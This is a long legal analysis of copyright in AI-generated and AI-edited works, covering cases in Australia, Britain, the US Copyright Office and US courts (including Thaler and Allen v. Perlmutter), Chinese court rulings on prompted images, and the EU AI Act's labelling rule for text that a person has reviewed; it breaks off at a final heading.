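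Many people had collected and checked subscribers' details for Telstra's directories. But the judges looked for whoever had given the directories their final form, and found that a computer system applying set rules had done most of that work. Justice Perram accepted that a person who controls a program can be the author of its output, but only if that person directs or shapes the form it takes.

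*Acohs v. Ucorp*, decided on appeal in 2012, concerned safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals. Acohs's staff entered information about a product, and the company's system generated the sheet's HTML code, the instructions a browser uses to display a page. Acohs claimed copyright in that code. The court found that no human had written it. The staff had not written any code, and the programmers had written the routines used to generate all the sheets but not the code for any particular sheet. Acohs argued that the two groups were joint authors, but they had not collaborated on individual sheets in the way joint authorship requires.

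Much like Jones in *Nova*, the programmers in *Acohs* devised the logic a machine would later use to produce each item. British law can make a person the items' author for doing this, but Australian law gave the programmers rights only in the program they had written.

### A spell-checker, a rendering program and a directory

When a novelist uses a spell-checker, the program is an assisting instrument in Kaminstein's sense, and its share of the novel is negligible. The situation is different when a person's only contribution to an existing text is to correct it. *Torah Soft* cites a 1967 ruling, *Grove Press v. Collectors Publication*, about an edition of a public-domain book with some 40,000 changes to punctuation, spelling, quotation marks and typographical errors. The judge considered them all trivial and within the abilities of a high school student. Accepting every suggestion a spell-checker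 makes on an AI-written report would be just as trivial, however many there were.

A rendering program is a harder case because it does so much of the work. Suppose an artist builds a three-dimensional scene, places the lights and chooses the angle, and the program then spends a night calculating the colour of every pixel. Scheindlin wrote of the lion's share of "the creativity" when discussing art programs but of "the work" when discussing Torah Soft's program. Here the artist supplies most of the creativity and the program does most of the work. After *Feist* only the creativity should count, which makes the artist the author. Perram would probably agree, since the artist shapes the form of the picture. Section 9(3) does not apply to the picture because it has a human author.

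The authorship of engineering drawings like those in *Design Data* is less certain. The user may make many decisions, but if loads and building codes determine them, the drawing may contain little creative expression by anyone.

An automated telephone directory has no copyright in the United States because, like Rural's white pages, it is not original enough. In Australia it has none because it has no author. In Britain the company that arranged for its production could try to claim copyright under section 9(3), but would have to explain how the listings were original. It might not need to show originality, because since 1998 British law has had a separate database right, which protects substantial investment in collecting or checking data and does not require creativity.

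## The US Copyright Office and edited AI images

American law has no equivalent of Britain's section 9(3), so a picture with no human author has no copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, spent more than seven years challenging this rule. In 2018 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", and named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

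The U.S. Copyright Office summarised the appeals court's reasoning in a later brief. Under the Copyright Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an applicant must state the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make no sense for a machine, so the judges held that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". That phrase concerns who can be the original author and does not rule out people who edit a machine's first draft. The judges accepted that people can own work they make with AI.

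*Thaler* settles, at least for the courts in Washington, that a machine cannot be an author, but it leaves open how much a person using one must do to become the author. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture by itself. When he later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, the judges held that he had raised the point too late. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear his case sets no precedent.

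### Two thresholds

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (March 2023) set two thresholds for applicants who say they did some of the work themselves, as most do. They must exclude AI-generated content from their claim if it is "more than de minimis". They can claim copyright in their changes to AI-generated material only if they alter it "to such a degree that the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection".

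The first threshold concerns what the machine contributed, and the second concerns what the person did. A novel with one AI-written chapter exceeds both, so the novelist can register the book without that chapter. A generated portrait that someone has brightened and cropped exceeds the first but probably not the second, which leaves nothing to register. The "degree" of change required is set by the standard from *Feist*, which requires some creativity in the change rather than a particular amount of it.

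An applicant for a work with AI-generated material uses the Standard Application, the only form with a field for excluded material, and briefly describes the human contribution and the AI content. An applicant who is unsure can simply state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for an examiner to get in touch. The Office may cancel a registration if it learns that the owner left out essential information, and a court may disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led to a refusal.

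Two footnotes in the 2023 guidance are important for editing. Under the first, an artist who edits a picture in Photoshop remains its author, but the Office analyzes edits made with Photoshop's AI features like any other AI output. The second covers follow-up prompts, such as asking a chatbot to rewrite a passage with more emphasis on one point. The Office accepted that these may give the user more influence, but it still regarded the machine as determining how they are carried out.

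In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office kept both thresholds and explained further what can meet the second. A person may own creative changes to an output, a creative selection or arrangement of several outputs, or their own earlier work where it remains visible in an output. In *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Authors Alliance welcomed the clarity about arrangement but thought some of the Office's other positions did not fully reflect the complexity of AI-generated works.

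### Touching up, arranging and supplying a picture

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who wrote the text and made the images with Midjourney, an image generator. The Office registered the book, then learned that the images were made with Midjourney, and in February 2023 replaced the registration with a narrower one. The new registration covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the images and placed them with the words on each page. It did not cover the images themselves, although Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

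Kashtanova had also retouched some of the pictures. In one, the edits altered the lips and mouth of Zarya, the heroine. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* reports that the Office found these changes too minor and imperceptible to be creative. The Office did not rule out the rest of the retouching. It said that substantive edits to individual images "could provide human authorship", and that the new registration would then cover them.

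The Copyright Office called the edits to a mouth in Zarya "imperceptible," which is a judgment about how much changed. Amount is an awkward measure here because altering a few pixels at the corner of a mouth can turn a neutral face into a sneer, and the Supreme Court gave the photographer Sarony credit for drawing out the expression he wanted from Oscar Wilde. The Office was probably right about Zarya if nobody could see the difference, but the decision is weak support for a general rule that small edits don't count.

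Kashtanova later used a different method for *Rose Enigma*, registered in March 2023. The artist drew a masklike face with stems, rosebuds and four leaves, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers growing out of her head. The resulting image kept the mask's outline, the position of the features and the arrangement of the flowers. Kashtanova disclaimed what the AI had added, such as the realistic lips and the lighting. The Office registered the drawing to the extent that it was "clearly perceptible" in the image and separable from the AI-generated parts.

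Ankit Sahni also started with his own picture, but the Copyright Office refused to register the image he made from it. He gave an AI painting app called RAGHAV his photograph of the sun setting behind a building, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to apply, and a setting for how strongly to apply it (Masutani, 2023). He called the result *SURYAST*. Sahni argued that he had chosen the sunset, the clouds, the contours of the building and a composition with sky in the upper two thirds, and that the app was only an assistive tool like a camera or photo-editing software, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Copyright Office Review Board Denies AI-Human Authorship Claim for Third Time*. The Office's Review Board, which hears final appeals within the agency, rejected his argument in December 2023 because he had too little control over what the app produced.

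In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguished *SURYAST* from Kashtanova's image because the photograph Sahni had put in was not clearly visible in the result. This is hard to reconcile with Sahni's description. If the building's outline and the proportions of the sky carried over from the photograph, they are much like the outline of Kashtanova's mask. Sahni presumably still owns the copyright in the photograph, so someone who copied its composition from *SURYAST* might infringe that copyright. India registered *SURYAST* in 2020 with the app as co-author, then issued a notice of withdrawal a year later. Currier notes that Sahni's company has since sued over the American refusal in a federal court in California.

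### Regional edits and *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Some tools let a user change one part of a generated picture and keep the rest. The 2025 report describes an example from Midjourney's website. The user asks for a "meadow trail lithograph", picks one of the resulting images and enlarges it. The user then draws freehand around a region, changes the prompt to "meadow stream lithograph", and chooses among new versions in which only that region differs. The user can repeat this as often as they like.

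The Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". It decides case by case whether the result is creative enough, but noted in a footnote that it generally will not register a combination of only two or three elements, because choosing so few involves too little creativity. Adding one stream to one meadow would probably not qualify.

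Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by generating a picture of a woman and then regenerating parts of it in roughly 35 separate edits, which added, among other things, the melted slice of cheese on her head. The Copyright Office at first refused to register the work. At the end of January 2025, after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of the process, the Office registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

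Keirsey's copyright covers the way he arranged the fragments, not the individual fragments, so he did not need to draw any of them. His work is closer to making a collage than to retouching, which makes his case easier than that of Kashtanova's redrawn lips, even though the lips were edited by hand. Someone who directs a machine through dozens of regional changes can own the copyright in the arrangement, while someone who paints one small correction by hand may get no copyright at all. This makes sense if copyright depends on creative choices, but it would surprise anyone who thinks of human editing as work done without AI.

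### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. That September he applied to register it, listing himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner had seen the publicity and asked what he had done to make the image, including which prompts he had used.

Allen would not reveal the prompts. He said that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. He described them only in general terms, saying they covered the picture's subject, genre, tone, colours, composition, era and realism.

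He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and that Midjourney returned four images each time. He used its "variations" feature to get four more images similar to one he had chosen, and picked one of those. He then enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, used Photoshop to "beautify and adjust various cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts", and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, a separate program.

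The examiner accepted that Allen had "added new creative authorship" after Midjourney finished, and offered to consider a registration limited to what he had added. Allen declined, so the Office refused the application. It also rejected his two requests for reconsideration, the second in September 2023, as IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reports. The Review Board found that the AI image "remains in substantial form in the final Work" and that Allen had to disclaim it. The Board deliberately left his use of the upscaling program Gigapixel AI out of its decision, so it did not settle whether upscaling counts as a human edit. Upscaling probably would not have helped Allen much, because the program decides what detail to add.

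Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024. He asked for judgment in his favour on 25 August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him nine days later, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The government answered on 16 January 2026.

In that brief, the U.S. Copyright Office said Allen "likely could have successfully registered the Work" if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. The disclaimer could have been a few words long. The government compared it to a publisher adding an introduction and illustrations to a public-domain novel and leaving the novel out of its claim. It also denied any hostility to AI and said the Office had by then registered thousands of works made with AI, up from the hundreds it had counted a year earlier.

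In 2023 the Review Board said only that Allen could apply again and argue that his changes were creative enough to protect, so they would still have had to meet the second threshold. The government now concedes that the Office would have issued a certificate, but it does not identify any edit that would have qualified. Removing flaws and artefacts seems closer to Kashtanova's changes to a character's lips, which the Office found too minor to protect, than to Keirsey's cheese image, which it registered.

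Allen's refusal to disclaim the Midjourney material is still easy to understand. The subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical in the Midjourney image and the finished picture. A disclaimer would have limited his claim to the retouching and excluded almost everything people admire about the work.

The case was still pending in late May 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running list of its coverage, had nothing newer than January 2026 when it was archived that June, and no later ruling has been found. Even if Allen wins, he might not get his certificate, because the government argues that the judge could only send the application back for reconsideration. The judge could also rule for the Office on the fairly narrow ground that Allen had to disclaim any more than trivial part of the picture that he did not author. The court would then not have to decide whether a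 prompt can ever make someone an author.

### Is re-prompting a kind of editing?

Allen says that he refined his idea more than 600 times. A novelist who went through 600 drafts would clearly have edited the book, and some respondents to the Office's 2023 call for comments saw prompting similarly. A Christian publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting to a painter who dabs at a canvas until it looks right. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

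In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison between revising prompts and revising drafts. It said that resubmitting a revised prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The time spent is irrelevant under *Feist*. In Allen's case, he could only take the whole picture or try again at each stage, and the government added that nothing in the record showed that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

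Most of the evidence that prompts do not fully control the image comes from Midjourney's documentation. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs with different shapes, shades and eye colours. Users who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. In an example from Kashtanova's case, a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. When the Office tested a long prompt for a cat in spectacles reading a newspaper, the system added an unrequested human hand holding the paper.

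These examples show convincingly that short prompts leave most of a picture unspecified. They are weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which may have been much longer, but he has little ground to object because he kept them secret. The government also argued that even long prompts would not have helped his case, since no written description can specify everything in a complex picture and Midjourney fills in the rest.

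Prompting Midjourney is only partly like rolling dice. Even if Midjourney did not retain Allen's earlier prompts, he remembered them and could change his wording in response to what he saw. Unlike a new roll of the dice, the "variations" feature gave him pictures close to one he had already picked. The Office also notes in its report that Midjourney users can fix the "seed", the number that starts the generation process, and get nearly identical images each time they repeat a prompt. A user could therefore keep the seed constant, change one word, and see fairly clearly how that word affected the image.

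The Copyright Office said that the issue is how much control a person has, whether or not they can predict the result, so its position doesn't depend on randomness. Even if a system always returned the same picture for a prompt that didn't mention the cut of a dress, the system would still have designed the dress.

This is also why supplying material differs from describing it. If someone writes a story in the first person and asks a chatbot to change it to the third person, many of their own sentences will still be recognisable in the output. Someone who only asks for a story in that style contributes just an idea.

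In a footnote, the government set aside the harder question of image models released since early 2025 that can revise a picture step by step in plain English. A user can ask for the dress to be made green and nothing else to change, and often get exactly that. This is editing in the ordinary sense of the word. The Office's 2023 footnote on follow-up prompts weighs against the user's claim to authorship, because the machine still determines how the instruction is carried out. Its 2025 passage on regional edits supports the claim, because the user decides what changes and where.

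The 2025 approach seems the better guide. It should hardly matter whether a person selects the dress by drawing around it or by naming it. One instruction to make a dress green would still be too little, since a colour change on its own is barely creative. Thirty or forty instructions that settle where the figures stand, what they hold and how the light falls begin to resemble *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. The outcome would also depend on whether the model leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, because if it redraws the background each time, the user can only accept or reject whole images.

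### Cameras and adopted accidents

Allen's other main argument is that Midjourney is like a camera, and that a person can be an author without physically making the picture. The government agrees with the second point, and cites a case in which a man gave a printer a set of maps with detailed instructions for combining them. An appeals court held that he could be the author although he never touched the press. The printer only had to follow his instructions. The government says Allen specified his picture in far less detail, and compares him to an art collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

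Even if the camera comparison worked, it would not give Allen copyright in the whole image. The government cites *Harney v. Sony*, a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders in front of a church. The appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky, because he had created none of them. The same reasoning would separate what Allen originated in his image from what he did not, which was the purpose of the disclaimer.

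Commenters also asked the Office about Jackson Pollock, who could not fully control where his paint landed, and about nature photographers, who cannot control when an animal walks past a stationary camera. The Office replied that chance affected their work but did not determine it, because Pollock chose the colours, layers and movements of his own body, and the photographers chose the place, angle and exposure.

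Allen then relies on *Alfred Bell*, the mezzotint case in which Frank suggested that a copyist startled by thunder could adopt the accidental result. Allen argues that a person can likewise adopt a picture he did not fully foresee, which lawyers call authorship by adoption.

Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo examined the theory in *Authors and Machines*, a 2019 law review article that the Office quotes. They concluded that approving a finished work is no substitute for helping to give it physical form, though that help can be indirect or even inadvertent. Treating approval as enough would credit the wrong person as author, they argued, and "would effectively vest adopters with rights in ideas." Before the picture is generated, the adopter has only an idea of what they would like, so copyright based on approval would reward that idea.

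Daniel Gervais, another law professor, made the same point to the Office with an everyday example. A shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance may find a perfect match in a gallery, but the shopper did not paint it. Allen nearly concedes this, since he accepts that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

On this view, the thunderclap example still holds, but it supports a narrower claim than Allen needs. The startled engraver was already cutting lines into the plate, so the slip was in his own marks. Likewise, if Allen's hand had slipped while he was retouching the image in Photoshop and left a streak of light he liked across the stage, he could probably claim the streak, but he could not use the same argument to claim the stage itself.

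A person who selects and combines many AI outputs can get a copyright in the combination. The Office holds that picking a single image is not a creative act in itself, but it protected Kashtanova's choice and placement of many images in a comic book. The theory of adoption fails because it would give a person ownership of a whole output for the single act of choosing it.

### What a copier may take

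The US Copyright Office considers each human change to an AI image separately, so copyright can grow with the editing. A person who repaints one figure owns the copyright in that figure, and a person who repaints the whole scene may own the copyright in nearly all of it. The Office still has to decide whether each change is original, but a mistake about one change affects only that change. A labelling rule, by contrast, has to classify a whole text as either human or AI work, so a few extra edits can change how all of it is treated.

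Others may freely use the parts of these works that copyright doesn't protect. A reader of *Zarya of the Dawn* may print one of the Midjourney images on a shirt, or use several in a new comic with a different story, as long as those images include no edits that Kashtanova owns. The reader may not reprint the text or reproduce the pages as Kashtanova laid them out. Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) describes this as an advantage because limits on copyright let other artists build freely on the images. Someone could cut a small AI-generated fragment out of *A Single Piece of American Cheese* and use it elsewhere, but copying the whole picture would also copy Keirsey's arrangement.

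Allen's picture is unusual because anyone can compare it with the AI-generated image he edited. The government printed the Midjourney image beside the finished version on the second page of its brief, which is in a public court file. In the government's view, a poster company could copy the Midjourney image without infringing any copyright, but copying the finished version might infringe Allen's copyright in his retouching.

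Most people who copy an edited AI image will have only the finished version, so they cannot see which parts a person added, and the registration may not identify those parts. The government defends disclaimers as a way to give courts and the public an accurate record of what an author owns, but the Office requires only a "brief statement" and does not ask which tools were used or how much of the work each one produced. From a note that the claim excludes "some AI-generated images", people can learn that part of the work is free to copy, but not which part. A cautious company may then avoid copying any of the picture, in which case a modest amount of editing will have deterred copying even of the parts that copyright does not protect.

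Copyright exists without registration, but American owners generally need a registration, or a refusal, before they can sue. A registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but if the registration disclaims the AI-generated material, the presumption covers only the human additions. The owner must still show that the defendant copied those additions, which may be hard without the original output or a record of the edits. Keirsey had his time-lapse video, and Allen has both versions of his picture. But a company selling posters of Allen's picture would mainly want the composition and the figures, which the Office says he does not own.

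## Chinese court rulings on prompted and edited images

A record of the creative process can matter even more in China than in the United States, because Chinese courts consider everything a person did, from the first idea to the final choice of picture. Someone who did enough can own the whole image, including the parts the AI generated. In a case about text, a court awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan for the copying of an article, which carried a note saying that Tencent's Dreamwriter program had written it automatically, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated content*. The leading case on images, *Li v. Liu*, came later, in November 2023. *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) identifies it as the first Chinese ruling on copyright in AI-generated images.

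### Three adjustments to a portrait

In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a close-up of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, with the hashtag "AI illustration". Four days later a man named Liu used it to illustrate his own poem online, without the watermark that showed Li's user ID. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

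Li recreated the process on video, and the Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 11279* (2023) lists the steps. He downloaded a model for portraits of Asian women and an add-on for figures in traditional Chinese dress. His prompt covered the medium (a photorealistic colour photo), the subject (a "japan idol" with reddish-brown plaits), the evening light and the look of the film. A much longer negative prompt listed things to keep out, such as cartoons and extra fingers. He also set several numbers, including the height of the image and the seed. After seeing the first result, he made three changes:

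- He set the strength of the add-on to 0.75.
- He changed the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199.
- He added more words to the prompt, including "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera".

The last change produced the picture he posted. He drew none of it, and none of these steps involved retouching.

The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn basically all the lines and colours. But Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the result, which they counted as intellectual investment. The judges found that the prompts determined the figure and her appearance, the parameters affected the layout, and the adjustments reflected his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment". They contrasted his picture with a "mechanical" result, which anyone following the same formula would get. Li had shown in court that changing a prompt or a parameter produced a different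 picture, and the judges inferred that different users would make different pictures.

That inference is the weakest part of the ruling. Different inputs do give different pictures, but the user may not have chosen the differences. Li's second change lowered the seed by one. Nobody can predict what that will do to a face, so the change is a clear example of what the US Copyright Office calls re-rolling. His third change is better evidence of a choice, because the prompt "viewing at camera" determines where the woman looks. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) credits Li with selecting more than 150 prompts and arranging their order. But most of those were negative terms, and he had copied nearly all of the negative terms from an online forum, in a list that excludes watermarks four times.

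The judges also considered whether using an image generator is like hiring a painter. A client who describes a picture to a painter is not normally its author, because the painter uses judgment in making it. The judges reasoned that an AI model has no will of its own and is not a legal person, so the user must be the creator. They ruled out the model's developer, who had no intention of making this picture and whose licence claimed no rights in the output. But ruling out the model and its developer doesn't make the user the author, because a picture may have no author at all, as the US Copyright Office concludes when someone supplies only prompts. The judges made a stronger policy argument, that copyright should encourage people to create with new tools. They compared image generators to smartphone cameras, which also reduced the effort a picture takes.

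Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, the lowest sum the statute allowed. He had shown the judges an online listing that offered more than 12,000 AI pictures of women for 9.9 yuan. The judges added that although Li had contributed enough to own the image as its author, he should still tell the public that he had used AI, and that his hashtag was sufficient.

### A half heart and three butterfly chairs

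Li made all the adjustments inside the generator, but a court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, considered a picture that its maker had also edited afterwards. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes how the maker, Lin, used Midjourney to create an image of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape, and then refined it in Photoshop. Lin posted the picture and registered the copyright. An inflatables company and a property company then posted very similar images. *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (China IP Law Update) reports that the property company also built a three-dimensional version at one of its developments, and that the judges began by checking the AI tool's user agreement.

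The Changshu court ruled in October 2024 and announced the decision the following March. According to LexBlog, it held that Lin's image had copyright but that a three-dimensional work with a similar concept did not infringe it. In the United States, Lin could have claimed at most the Photoshop changes. In Changshu, the retouching was one part of a longer process, so it mattered much less whether it would have qualified for copyright alone. Lin's copyright still does not stop others from building half a heart that is completed by its reflection in the water.

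A court in Wuhan also sided with the person who made an image, Liu and Chen reported in February 2025 in *Wuhan court backs netizen in AI art dispute*. A woman named Wang had posted an AI image that received 35,000 likes, and a technology company used it to advertise AI painting courses. Wang said she had conceived the idea, typed the keywords and made adjustments.

Twelve days after the Changshu announcement, another Jiangsu court, in Zhangjiagang, reached the opposite conclusion. A designer named Feng used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, in pink, blue and orange, and posted them with her prompt, hoping to interest furniture manufacturers. The prompt described a "children's chair with jelly texture, shape of cute pink butterfly", with a glass texture and a light background, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated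 images are not protected by copyright* (2025). Feng sued for 200,000 yuan over a chair that a company later sold, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China*.

Feng lost her case. According to a summary by PYMNTS (2025), the judges considered Midjourney's output random, and Feng could neither reproduce the original pictures nor offer much evidence of creative choices. The judges refused copyright in both the prompt and the pictures, and China Law Insight calls the ruling the first in China to deny copyright to AI-generated pictures. Feng might have lost even with a copyright, because she was complaining about a three-dimensional chair and the Changshu judges had allowed a three-dimensional half heart.

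Feng's prompt was shorter than Li's and she said less about later adjustments, so the two results can be reconciled on their facts. But the cases probably differed more in evidence than in creativity. Li had his settings and seed, so he could generate the portrait again in front of the judges.

Reproducibility is a poor test of creativity. Anyone who copies another person's prompt, settings and seed can reproduce a picture without making any choices of their own, and few painters could paint the same canvas twice. Reproducing an image mainly confirms that the claimant described the steps accurately. Judges still need to decide whether those steps were creative.

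### The cat pendant

In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court placed *Li v. Liu* first in its collection of typical AI cases, *涉人工智能典型案例* (北京互联网法院, 2025). Six days later it announced a ruling, upheld on appeal, against the claimant Zhou, a content creator who had kept no records. Zhou had made an image called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" during a business partnership with a Beijing technology company and shared it in a group chat. The company later used the image in promotions on several platforms.

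The company said that both sides had worked on the prompts and chosen the material together. Zhou had no original prompts or generation records and offered only recreations made during the lawsuit. Zhou had made these with a software feature that describes an existing image, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. The judges held that this described the finished pendant and did not recover the commands that had produced it. They also found that the recreations were neither consistent nor comparable with the original process, according to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*.

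Li's video was also a reconstruction, but he reproduced the disputed picture by entering his prompts, model and seed, whereas Zhou had started from the picture and worked backwards. Li's opponent, Liu, had found the picture on the internet and could not say where, so nobody gave the judges a competing account of how Li made it. Zhou's opponent claimed to have helped make the image, and no one could tell from the finished image which of them had chosen what.

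One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, said that whoever asserts a right must prove it, as with any other work. In practice the burden is heavier for AI-generated images. Wang thought generating an image takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to look more closely at what each user did. The judge suggested that creators keep their prompts, successive versions, sketches and records of what they selected and changed, which Wang called "leaving traces of the process".

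*China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, in which claimants have a weaker case if they lack records or cannot get the same output from the same prompts. Expecting the same output is harsh on people who use a system that changes between versions, because a prompt they saved honestly may stop producing the same picture.

### Prompts, short dramas and a question left open

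A complete log of prompts does not give its owner copyright in the prompts themselves. In November 2025 a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district rejected a claim over six sets of Midjourney prompts that someone had allegedly copied to make similar images. The judges found that the prompts were unordered lists of common terms, such as "Art Nouveau style", according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). More elaborate and specific prompts might qualify for copyright, according to Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026).

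This is somewhat hard to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, because Li's prompt was also a list of common terms, and the Beijing judges gave him credit for selecting and ordering them. The rulings are compatible if Li's credit was for the whole process of making the picture, not for the prompt alone. A prompt too ordinary to protect may still be one of many choices that together make a picture protectable, just as a photographer's choice of shutter speed can contribute to a copyrighted photograph without being protected itself.

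China's Supreme People's Court has not settled how copyright applies to AI output. On 7 September 2026 it issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, which deliberately left out questions on which agreement was still difficult, according to 最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The drafters' commentary lists copyright in AI output among those questions, according to 安 (2026), *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. For patents, the guidance treats a person who uses AI as the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features, and it allows no patent for an invention to which no person contributed substantially.

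Lower courts have also ruled on video. In a case reported in September 2026, a Wuhan court held a company liable for copying another company's AI-assisted drama of 47 short episodes, about an hour in all. The copier's account had taken the whole series one day after its release, changed the title and inserted advertisements, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). In Guangzhou, two people received suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 works. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* describes this as China's first criminal verdict over AI-generated short dramas. The defendants argued that the dramas were automated output, but the judges pointed to the original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts that the makers had supplied.

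The cases about those dramas were easier than the one about Li's portrait. A script written by a person is already a work before AI is used, much like the drawing that Kashtanova gave to an image generator. The copiers also took the dramas in full, so the judges had little reason to separate the human parts from the rest.

### The advantage of keeping a log

After the pendant ruling, how far a picture differs from the machine's first attempt matters less in Beijing than whether its maker can explain the choices and support the explanation with records. If two illustrators each spend a day on a picture, make the same choices and get equally good results, the one who saved the prompts, rejected versions and Photoshop layers has a good chance of winning in court, while the one who has only the final file will probably lose.

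Jason Allen, who refused to show the US Copyright Office his prompts, would therefore have had a weak case in a Beijing court. If he had produced all 624 of them, a Chinese court might have recognized his copyright in the whole image.

A long prompt log doesn't necessarily show more creative input. Six hundred entries may only show that someone regenerated the image six hundred times, while an illustrator who thinks carefully before typing may get the right picture on the third attempt. Creators can also invent a history afterwards, as Zhou's recreations show, because software can now supply a plausible prompt for almost any image. Records that a platform saves automatically as the work is made are harder to fake, and Linklaters suggests that developers build automatic saving into their tools.

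The Beijing court does not expect everyone to keep such records. Its 2025 collection also includes a dispute over a platform that used an algorithm to find and remove AI-generated content. According to National Law Review's summary, the ruling requires platforms to give reasonable explanations for these decisions, particularly where it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from users of how they created the content. An artist can save the files in case they need to sue over a copied picture, but someone who types a short comment online has no reason to record how they wrote it.

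## The EU rule for AI text that a person has reviewed

The EU AI Act's rule for text depends on human review, not editing, so checking an AI-written article can determine whether it needs a label, even if the editor changes nothing. The same check gives the editor no rights under American copyright law.

The rule is in the second half of Article 50(4) and has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. This duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. There is a separate exception for some police uses. Deepfakes come under the first half of Article 50(4), which has no exception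 for human review.

The Act does not define review. Thirteen days before the rule took effect, the European Commission set out its interpretation of the Act in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

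The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A newspaper is a deployer, but the journalists it employs and platforms that only host other people's articles are not. Publishers outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text.

### Which texts the rule covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Text on a company's internal network or in a small private chat group doesn't count. The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest. The European Commission reads that phrase broadly to include politics, public services, the courts, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development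 that people might reasonably debate.

The rule covers, for example, an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision, and a storm warning that a meteorological institute generates for social media. It also covers a lifestyle article comparing diets for a particular disease, even if AI altered only parts of it. It does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Nor does it cover advertising copy, unless the copy makes claims about things like health, consumer safety or sustainability.

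The council example matters most for newspapers. A person wrote and presumably checked the original article, but the summary is a separate text that needs either its own review or a label.

Publishers do not have to label texts they published before 2 August 2026. A text that a model wrote in July and a website published in August needs a label. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that such a text is exempt if it meets the conditions for reviewed text.

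### What counts as review

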